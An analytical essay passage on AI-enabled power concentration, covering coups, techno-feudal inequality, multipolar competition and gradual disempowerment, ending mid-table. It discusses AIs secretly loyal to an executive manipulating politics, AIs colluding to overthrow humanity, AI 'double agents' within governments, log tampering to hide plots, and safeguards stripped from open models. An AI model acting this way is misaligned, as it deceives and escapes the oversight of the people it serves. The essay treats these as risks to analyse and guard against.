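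The total is uncertain in other ways too. Torges says it could reasonably be a few points lower, or about 25% if it included less likely candidates such as terrorist groups and lone military officers. It would fall if the limit were five people instead of 25. The assumptions that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved matter more. If there is an even chance that both hold, Torges's figures imply an overall risk of about 12%, plus any risk of coups in a world where alignment fails. The ranking of the routes seems more trustworthy than the total, because it rests on the fact that heads of government already command armed forces and companies do not.

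### Could anyone stop it?

A plot that needs hundreds of officers and engineers is hard to keep secret because any of them might talk. Secrecy is easier for a chief executive whose AI staff do the engineering, because the executive could be the only person who knows. But AI staff leave records. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators read transcripts to work out what hundreds of agents had been doing. A plot inside an AI company would leave similar evidence, though the plotter might be able to alter the logs or keep others from reading them.

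Forethought wants outside groups to audit models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties, and security measures strong enough to bind senior executives as well as outsiders. *Plan A* goes further by requiring companies to publish their AI research, partly so that people can see what values go into the AIs. These measures would not help much once a ruler was strong enough to cancel them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but says that some are beyond any one person's power to remove. It also thinks that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

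A takeover might not need a visible coup. The AI Futures Project's essay *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* considers an AI that is secretly loyal to its company's chief executive and uses its influence to tilt politics in the executive's favour. A commenter on the essay doubts that subtle manipulation, for example through social media algorithms, could raise the odds of success more than tenfold. Even a tenfold increase would turn one chance in a thousand into only about one in a hundred. The commenter calls this a low-confidence guess, and nobody has good evidence on how far a very capable manipulator could influence an election or a cabinet.

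Governments are a more serious obstacle for companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. A company would have to grow enormously and visibly before it could challenge a large state by ordinary means. It would also need land, electricity and chips in places the police could reach.

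*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the growth might happen too fast for anyone to react. The top companies have been within a few months of one another, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But once AI speeds up AI research, the same lead could mean a much larger gap in ability. Police and armed forces might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If it answered to the company, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company might also keep its best AI off the market and use it to develop weapons in private.

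Cotra's remedies address these two dangers. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company, and a third party would check both. She also considers keeping several companies level, but points out that a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety work. The policy that best protects against a single human ruler might therefore make a takeover by AI more likely.

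Events in 2026 give some idea of how willing governments are to act. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The article also reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The pledge is weak evidence about what a government could do if it felt threatened, because a government may have powers it chooses not to use. It is better evidence against assuming that governments will act early.

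Boards and shareholders may not act either. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, went public in June 2026 with Elon Musk holding about 85% of the votes, and only the class of shares that Musk controls can vote to remove him (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism*). Controlling a company is far from controlling a country, but nobody inside a company run this way can overrule its head.

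If governments do step in, the danger may move from companies to governments. A commenter on Cotra's essay, Linch, thinks it much more likely that the state will partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, giving the executive branch much control over what AIs are trained to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, in remarks quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. An AI company has an obvious interest in warning about government abuse, but the warning is consistent with Torges's estimates, in which most of the risk involves a head of government. The power of governments to stop companies is a good reason to expect fewer corporate dictators, but it does little to make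 dictatorship by a president less likely.

### How bad would it be?

The economist Bryan Caplan gives the classic pessimistic answer in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan argues that they needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power and used most of it to remake people. Rulers wanted farmers to give up their land and citizens to live for the state, which people would not do without the threat of terrible punishment.

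Caplan also thinks that such regimes could last much longer than they have so far. The Soviet Union and China both became milder after a dictator died and the successors lost their taste for terror. Free neighbours also made the failures of these systems hard to hide. Succession would be less of a problem if dictators lived longer and had better ways of testing officials for loyalty, and a world government would have no neighbours to expose its failures. Caplan put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would appear within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. That estimate predates the current debate about AI and rests on judgement, but loyal AI would clearly help such a regime with succession and surveillance.

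The hopeful view is that a ruler with loyal superintelligence would lack the usual motives for cruelty. Dictators purge officials because any of them might be a rival, and they exploit the population because armies and palaces cost money. A ruler with loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich with a tiny share of the world's output. Even a mostly selfish person might do that, out of mild kindness or a wish to be admired. Greenblatt argues that AIs might spare people because doing so would take so few of their resources. That argument is stronger for a human ruler, since almost every human cares at least a little about some other humans.

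Caplan's history is a strong reply to the idea that security and wealth would remove a ruler's motive to kill. That would be true if Stalin and Mao had killed only out of fear and need, but if they killed to reshape society, a secure ruler could continue the project with better tools and nobody to refuse the orders. Forethought makes a similar point about the ruler's allies. An ordinary tyrant has to keep some supporters content, but a ruler with loyal AI could replace them along with everyone else and act entirely on personal wishes.

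Abundance seems to make mass hunger less likely. If robots grow the food, a ruler would gain nothing from hunger, and it would happen only if the ruler wanted it. But wealth does not settle the quarrels over religion, ethnicity or ideology that have often led to persecution. A great deal would depend on the ruler's character, and there is some reason to be pessimistic about the character of someone who has just carried out a coup.

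Some optimists expect even a shallow ruler to improve in time. An immortal billionaire who has already bought everything they want might one day ask a superintelligent adviser for help in becoming wiser. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten thousand on any given day. If that chance stays the same, the ruler has about a 97% chance of asking at least once in a hundred years. If it halves every year, as the ruler becomes set in their habits and used to flattery, the chance that they ever ask is only about 7%. The optimistic result therefore depends almost entirely on assuming that power does not change the person who holds it. The ruler would also have to be sincere in asking and willing to accept the advice.

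A singleton need not be a dictator. Bostrom hopes a good one could end arms races, which would matter more if superintelligence made those races more dangerous. Some people would rather give this role to a well-meaning AI than to any person or committee. Critics call this view "handoverism", and people argued about it publicly in late 2026. After Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought AIs should have some decision-making power, Amodei said it was absurd to suggest he wanted humanity to surrender free will to AI. Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using aligned AIs to stop misaligned ones from becoming powerful enough to endanger the world.

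*Being Against Handoverism*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, takes a more pessimistic view of the choices. Mowshowitz thinks every known alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. A benevolent AI ruler would avoid the problem of human character but bring back the alignment problem in a harder form. Instead of having to understand what an operator wants, as an obedient AI does, it would need to have the right goals itself and keep them when nobody could correct it.

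Under a more modest proposal, the singleton might be a world body with the power to block a few things, such as secret superintelligence projects and weapons that could kill billions, while existing governments handled everything else. People could then keep different laws, religions and economies. If the limits held, this would be far better than rule by a committee with unlimited powers.

Even a narrow mandate may require very broad powers. To stop every secret AI project, the body would have to inspect every large data centre and be able to overpower any state that refused to let it in. Caplan regards world government as one of the main risk factors for lasting totalitarianism, even if people create it for good reasons. Forethought advises national armies to use several independent suppliers of military AI and to let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Applying the same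 rules to a world body could partly reduce the danger. The body could still act when its members agreed, but it would be slower, and one determined member might be able to block it.

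## Techno-feudal outcomes, with a few owners and a dependent majority

Dividing AI among several owners makes a dictatorship less likely, but it does not help people who own none of it. A techno-feudal outcome does not require anyone to seize power. Courts still enforce contracts, companies still compete, and elections may go on as before. Each step towards the majority's dependence on a few owners could be legal and ordinary, such as replacing a call centre with software and reinvesting the savings, so people might never notice a point at which to resist.

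### Two uses of the word

Some writers use "techno-feudalism" to describe the present. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argued in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that platform rents have already displaced capitalist profit. In his account, capitalists made goods and sold them in markets, whereas Amazon and Apple own the places where other people trade and charge for access. He compares developers who give Apple up to 30% of each sale to vassals, and users who supply reviews and data without pay to serfs. The French economist Cédric Durand similarly argues that big technology companies grow less by producing things than by controlling data and infrastructure that others need.

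The technology critic Evgeny Morozov had answered earlier statements of this view in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), arguing that the system is still capitalism. Google spends heavily on research, equipment and staff to produce a service, and capitalists have always used monopoly and political power alongside production. This is a good objection to the word "feudal", because a medieval lord could live off his land without improving it, while a technology company that stops investing is likely to fall behind its rivals.

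People who write about the long-term future mostly use "techno-feudalism" in a different sense. They predict that AI will make most labour worth little, so that income and political influence depend on ownership. Morozov's objection does not apply to this forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, which would make a few people much richer and most people poorer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him blaming the capitalist system for this, not AI.

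### Labour's share and the wage

Whether ownership comes to matter more than work depends largely on whether machines replace workers or need them. A production function, which gives an economy's output Y for any amount of capital K and labour L, shows why. Here is a simple one:

Y = (0.4K^0.5 + 0.6L^0.5)^2

Capital means machines, buildings and software. With this function, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machines per worker. Economists call the ratio of the second percentage to the first the elasticity of substitution, which here is 2. The table holds labour at 1 and compares this function with a similar one whose elasticity is 0.5, where machines are not much use without people to run them. In both, each unit of labour or capital earns its worker or owner what one more unit would add to output.

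| | Starting point, K = 1 | K = 100, elasticity 2 | K = 100, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 21.16 | 1.66 |
| Wage | 0.60 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| Owners' total income | 0.40 | 18.40 | 0.01 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 13% | 99% |

When machines replace workers easily, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 13%, yet the wage rises about 4.6-fold. Workers become richer but much less important to the economy. When machines need workers, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn almost nothing from it.

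Wages cannot fall in this example, because extra machines always add to what a worker can produce. They can fall if machines also become able to do tasks that only people could do before. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, automated in order from simple to complex. Automating a task raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by pushing people into the remaining tasks. Investment in new machines raises wages again, so whether they rise or fall overall depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

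In the model, labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, and from then on a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages climb quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. A long run of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

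Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise forever.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything.
- **Full automation in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Wages collapse early, but many hard tasks remain. Around the ninth year investment catches up and wages start to recover.

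The first result is fragile. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. AI that speeds up research would counteract this by raising the returns to both workers and owners. The model also treats everyone as one household that owns all the capital, so it can show wages collapsing but not who would fall into poverty, which depends on who owns the capital.

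### What the American figures show

Labour's share of output has been falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The economist Ray Perryman gives the usual postwar range as 60% to 66% (Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026)). On a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026)).

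US hourly pay still rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A rising wage with a falling labour share fits the example with easy substitution, but AI is only one possible cause. Labour's share was still over 64% in 2001 and fell sharply after the next two recessions, long before current AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the movement of factory work overseas among the reasons.

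Some of the income share that workers lost did not go to owners. Perryman notes that depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, takes nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income, and that computers wear out quickly. After depreciation and taxes, owners now receive 22.6% of income as profits, interest and rents, compared with about 17% in 2000. This gain is substantial, but only about half the size of the fall in labour's share.

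### The intelligence curse

A falling share of income would be less worrying if ordinary people kept their political power. The argument known as the intelligence curse is a reason to think they would lose it. States build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy people pay more tax, and companies offer good pay because they need staff. If AI did the work, neither would gain much from investing in people. Dean's essay on the consent that rulers need makes a similar point about soldiers and officials. The intelligence curse adds that neglect may ruin people's lives even if no ruler sets out to oppress them.

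The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for their people than their wealth would allow. A ruler who gets revenue from oil or minerals has little need of taxpayers. Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Both were very poor in 1971, when there were 263 child deaths per thousand births in Equatorial Guinea and 159 in Oman. By 2010 the rate had fallen to 9 in Oman but was still 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

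The comparison supports the argument only in part, because Oman's ruler did not need his people's taxes and built public services anyway. One explanation is that Gulf monarchs shared their oil money because they feared revolt. AI surveillance and armed drones might remove that fear. Norway escaped the resource curse in another way, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Most countries that found oil became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic tended not to.

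This suggests that strong democracies have a good chance of escaping the intelligence curse if they arrange to share AI income while voters still have bargaining power. But Norway needed people to run its rigs, ministries and army, and a fully automated state would not. There is also plenty of time to spot this in the public accounts, because company taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, compared with about 75% from oil in Saudi Arabia.

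### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a widely debated account of how unequal an automated world could become. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States.

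They expect full automation, which they define as labour no longer being necessary for producing what people value, to break this correction. Robots would stay useful however many there were, and the people who started richest and saved most would pull further ahead. They added in January 2026 that people might still work and that wages might even be very high.

Ownership is already concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of household-owned public stock, the next 9% held 39%, and the bottom half held 1%. If everyone in the earlier example with easy substitution earned the same wage, and all capital were distributed like this stock, a hundredfold increase in capital would raise the bottom half's income about fivefold but cut their share of all income from about 30% to 7%. The richest 1% would have about 45 times their original income and receive 47% of the total.

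Wealth shares may understate the problem. Poorer Americans keep about half their wealth in their homes, and cheap houses can't be used to make robots. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and small savers mostly cannot invest in them. When a company goes public, small investors may get some of the profits without much control, as at SpaceX.

Trammell and Patel expect a similar divergence between countries. Poor countries have caught up by combining cheap labour with imported equipment, but this would no longer work. People's wealth would depend almost entirely on inheritance. Someone who squandered a fortune could never earn it back, and neither could their children.

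They propose a steep tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth, preferably worldwide because capital moves easily. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, it would take around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country, but at 100% it would take one year. The low-tax country might then grow so fast that no other country could punish it without doing itself too much harm.

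In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that labour's share of income will fall a long way but doubts that it will approach zero. Investors build more machines only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so AI equipment might depreciate by 30% a year. If investors also require 3% for waiting, the equipment must return at least 33% a year to justify building more.

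In the earlier example, labour's share depends heavily on the return investors demand. With an elasticity of 2, the return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40% and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates. If investors demand 33%, they stop adding capital once it has doubled, and labour keeps about 52% of income. If they demand 15%, they never stop, and labour's share goes to zero. If better technology let the economy produce a little more than twice as much from the same inputs, labour's share would go to zero even if investors demanded 33%. Nobody knows which of these cases a highly automated economy would resemble, so Albrecht's objection makes a labour share of zero less certain without making it unlikely.

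Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers. Savers who want a certain return after tax will invest in fewer machines until the return before tax is high enough, and having fewer machines lowers wages. A worldwide tax would not solve this, since people could still avoid it by saving less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, perhaps by more than a capital tax does today, but think limiting inequality is worth the slower growth.

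Albrecht's argument is strongest while most people live on wages. Once they no longer do, the money they receive from the tax may matter more than the wages they lose. In the example with K = 100, taking a tenth of the owners' income would raise 1.84, equal to two thirds of all wages, before allowing for the lower investment. Critics also suggested a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, because it does not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel replied that this would spread spending but still let ownership, and the political power that comes with it, become completely concentrated.

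Other critics think Trammell and Patel worry about the wrong thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but points out several premises they do not state: people stay in control, people keep owning the capital, and the law protects property of any size. AIs allowed to own property would probably invest better than any human and end up with most of it. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, likewise expects today's billionaires to join everyone else at the bottom. If these critics are right, a techno-feudal society is a stage on the way to losing control to AI, and buying shares would not protect anyone for long.

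### How people might escape dependence

If humans keep control, an obvious protection is to own some of the machines. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks control of AI could be spread across many AI companies and their employees, investors, chip makers, power suppliers and landowners. They might rather keep existing laws and trade with one another than fight over who is in charge. Anyone with an index fund would get rich, and their taxes and gifts could support the rest. But people without stock, who made up 42% of Americans in 2022, would still depend on transfers. People in countries without an AI industry would have a weaker claim, since they could not vote for the taxes.

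Transfers to the dependent majority look affordable. Mowshowitz expects a fully automated economy to be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, if someone can enforce it. *Plan A* relies on a citizens' dividend. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become politically easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Borretti would tax landlords, whom he expects to capture most of the gains. Trammell and Patel also like such taxes, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them could do little to limit inequality.

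The harder problem is keeping democracy when the majority is no longer needed. Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, as well as because they are needed to produce them, and that societies could deliberately keep some of this destructive power widely shared. They compare this to going to the gym after physical work disappears. A commenter on the essay objects that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that if ordinary citizens were dangerous, the state would have a reason to want fewer of them. This is a strong objection to relying on threats, but people might still protect democracy by strengthening courts, constitutions and voting rights before they lose their economic importance.

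People may also keep wanting work done by other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson points out that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and that workers moved into jobs nobody had imagined. He expects human art, company and conversation to become more valuable because humans provide them. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

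Trammell and Patel answer that full automation could leave some performers and priests in work, as long as machine-made alternatives are good enough that people do not shift most of their spending to the human version as everything else gets cheaper. People who prefer human work also need money to pay for it. Parents may prefer a human teacher, but someone still has to fund the school. If the owners have most of the money, human workers will mainly serve the owners' tastes, much as cooks and musicians once served a noble household. These workers might live well, but they would still depend on the owners for their income.

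Alexander's main argument is that an underclass created by AI would probably last less than a generation. "Permanent underclass" became a catchphrase in Silicon Valley, where well-off people worried that they had only a few years left to get rich. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. *My AI Opinions*, published there in June, argues that an underclass would exist only from the time AI puts most people out of work until superintelligence either kills everyone or makes everything abundant. Alexander puts the chance of a longer-lasting underclass at 20%.

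A one in five chance is still fairly large. The estimate also depends on superintelligence following soon after ordinary AI has taken the jobs, and Alexander allows a one in four chance that more than fifty years will separate AI able to do 90% of office work from the kind of superintelligence he has in mind. If progress stops at ordinary automation, as in Borretti's scenario, no superintelligence arrives to end the underclass.

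Abundance would not reach everyone automatically either, though Alexander replies that passing some of it down would be easy. Having several owners instead of a dictator helps, because people would not depend on one person's kindness. Among a thousand owners, a few generous ones could provide for everyone else. But by Trammell and Patel's reasoning, the fortunes of owners who give a lot away grow more slowly than those of owners who reinvest everything, so the generous would hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. That share might still be enough for everyone else to live on, as long as the other owners left it alone.

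## Many powers and no one in charge

In a multipolar world, many governments, companies or AIs each hold part of the technology, and nobody controls all of it. No single ruler can force a terrible plan on everyone. But if competition pushes all the powers towards something bad for people, nobody can stop it.

### Why many powers might be safer

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares a future with one dominant AI to monotheism, and a future with many AIs of similar strength to polytheism. Millidge argues that having many AIs leaves room for mistakes, because people can learn from a badly aligned one and do better with the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect only one real attempt at alignment, mainly because they expect the first misaligned superintelligence to defeat everyone. Millidge points out that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have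 failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error with earlier systems, they had methods that worked reasonably well. A rogue AI among many would be more like a criminal, whom a society can contain as long as most of its members cooperate.

Values can also stay diverse and, unlike a singleton, a power that goes wrong has neighbours that could correct it. Groups that want different things could trade, each giving way on what matters less to it.

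None of this helps if the strongest power can destroy the others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks good defences could prevent that. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the idea to the bioweapon attack in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has already cured cancer and ageing.

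Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediately telling infected people to quarantine could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so each case would then cause fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak would die out. The 18-fold figure is generous, because cleaner air in an office prevents few infections if infected people are already staying at home. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles. But on Buterin's argument, even an imperfect defence could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose and might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

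The same essay predicts that developers with very capable AI will find nearly all security-critical bugs before releasing their software. It also recommends that people have a personal AI to check claims made by more persuasive AIs. All these defences depend on police forces and armies that the leading AI cannot hack or control.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that such independent forces would survive. In the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, he expects the leading AI projects to absorb, join with or crush their competitors. France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to a robot army built in the United States and China.

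Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic once one power is very far ahead, and concludes that AI should spread widely enough to prevent this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that Buterin has also proposed "adversarial interoperability", which means building products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission.

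Wider access to AI also gives more people the means of attack, and a commenter on Buterin's essay notes that users have already stripped the safeguards from many open models. Buterin does not want the most advanced AI to arrive sooner, and favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Such a treaty might slow the most dangerous systems, but it would do little about a harmful model that runs on ordinary computers.

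Having several AIs also protects people only if the AIs do not join forces against them. Finnveden and Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, disagree about this in the same discussion. Finnveden thinks that AIs with entirely separate histories might all turn out misaligned, overthrow humanity together and divide what they took. Davidson replies that a single faction could report the rest in return for a reward. Courts and contracts could back people's promise of that reward, while AIs plotting to break the law would have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden still thinks it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson answers that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI with modest wants might accept much less.

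### What free copying does to wages

Competition can hurt people even if nobody attacks anyone. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations, software copies of human brains. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises this economy as one that moves too fast for ordinary people to compete in, where most workers are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. The argument also applies to AIs that are not copied from brains.

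Suppose a digital worker costs $1 an hour in chips and electricity, and employers pay $50 an hour for its work. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies, and the extra workers bring the wage down. If the wage halves each time the workforce quadruples, it reaches $1 when there are 2,500 times as many workers. The copying then stops, because another copy would bring no profit. Together the workers earn 50 times as much as before, but each earns only what it costs to run. A human applying for the same job would also be offered $1 an hour, which is not enough to live on.

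Human wages rarely behave this way in rich countries, because raising and training another worker takes about twenty years and richer parents tend to have fewer children. A shortage of chips would not protect digital workers. If chip rents rose until a copy cost $10 an hour to run, the wage would stop falling at $10, but the extra $9 would go to the chips' owners.

Workers could do little about this by refusing to be copied, because a single skilled worker who agreed to unlimited copying could fill the whole market. Competition also works against minds that do anything for its own sake. If a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run, one that spends a tenth of its time on friendship or music costs about $1.11 per hour worked, and loses its job to one that works all the time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes where this might end: "a Disneyland with no children", a civilisation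 that keeps growing after it has eliminated consciousness.

Things might not go that far. Play and friendship could make some minds better at their work, and competition would then preserve these traits. Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) examines this possibility for a world of perhaps trillions of AIs. Governments could also limit copying or set a minimum wage for digital workers. But a country without such rules could produce the same goods more cheaply, so nearly every country would have to agree to them, which is hard to achieve when no one is in charge.

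### Losing influence without a takeover

Companies face similar pressure. Imagine an automated mine that supplies a steelworks, which supplies a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Each prefers to deal with other automated companies, which can agree a contract in seconds. Once such a loop makes everything it needs, the companies in it have no commercial reason to hire people, sell to them or keep their air clean. Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this a "production web" in 2023. It can happen without anyone intending harm, even when each company does just what its managers asked.

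The argument is weaker if people own the companies, because owners want food and clean air and can spend their profits on them. But owners who do this would fall behind those who reinvest everything. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate in which Critch gave a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. AI could remove this dependence gradually, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

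Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most people have money to spend because they are paid for their work. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which makes the switch to AI more likely. People might remain rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share of US output as remarkably stable, at around 60% for more than a century, but that claim is harder to defend after the share's record lows in 2026.

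Culture has also depended on people. A harmful ideology could spread, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs can create and pass on ideas, an ideology could outlast the people it harms. A small example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote so much about Sydney that their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like it.

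The state needs taxpayers and soldiers, as Dean and *The Intelligence Curse* also point out. Kulveit and colleagues add that it needs people to write, interpret and enforce its laws. Officials and judges can use their discretion when a rule produces a cruel result. If AI did this work, the law might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI, and politicians might not understand what they were voting for.

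Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state corrects a bad economy, or a healthy culture corrects a bad state, the correction can simply move the problem. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend entirely on the government, which no longer needs their taxes. If the government protects people from manipulative AI culture, it gains more power over what they read and believe. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, because the institutions people would use to stop it are losing their independence at the same time.

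Aligning each AI with its user would not be enough. Even if a manager's loyal AI warned that automation was weakening democracy, the manager would still lose customers by refusing to automate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AIs may own or decide, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

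### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios greatly underestimate how much people would resist, because the scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it down. People who lose out from new machines have often organised against them. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

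Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union may soften job losses through welfare and labour law, while China's government can tightly control how AI spreads. Most importantly, people may react before superintelligence arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI development. A prediction of disempowerment might then prove false because it frightened people into acting.

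This makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often brief and that a crushed revolt can strengthen those in power. Kulveit and colleagues had already suggested that governments with AI surveillance could predict unrest and shut it down, though Jedlička thinks they gave conflict too little attention. The timing of resistance matters a lot, because a general strike is a serious threat while the economy needs workers and the government needs soldiers, but a much smaller threat once they don't.

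Differences between countries do not resolve the question either. A cautious country could show others that people can limit AI and still live well, but if the limits greatly slowed its economic growth, it might become too weak to defend those limits. The critique would be stronger if it showed that a country could restrain AI without falling far behind.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Researchers can already study how AIs working for different people interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own AI agent with a single agent that served everyone. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each. Every scenario involved something scarce, so the users could not all get what they wanted. The requests were easy enough for one agent to handle, so poor results mostly reflected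 poor coordination.

The table gives Claude Opus 5's results in three settings. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot was rebooked.

| What users share | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to exchange messages | One agent each, after the best fix |
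|---|---|---|---|
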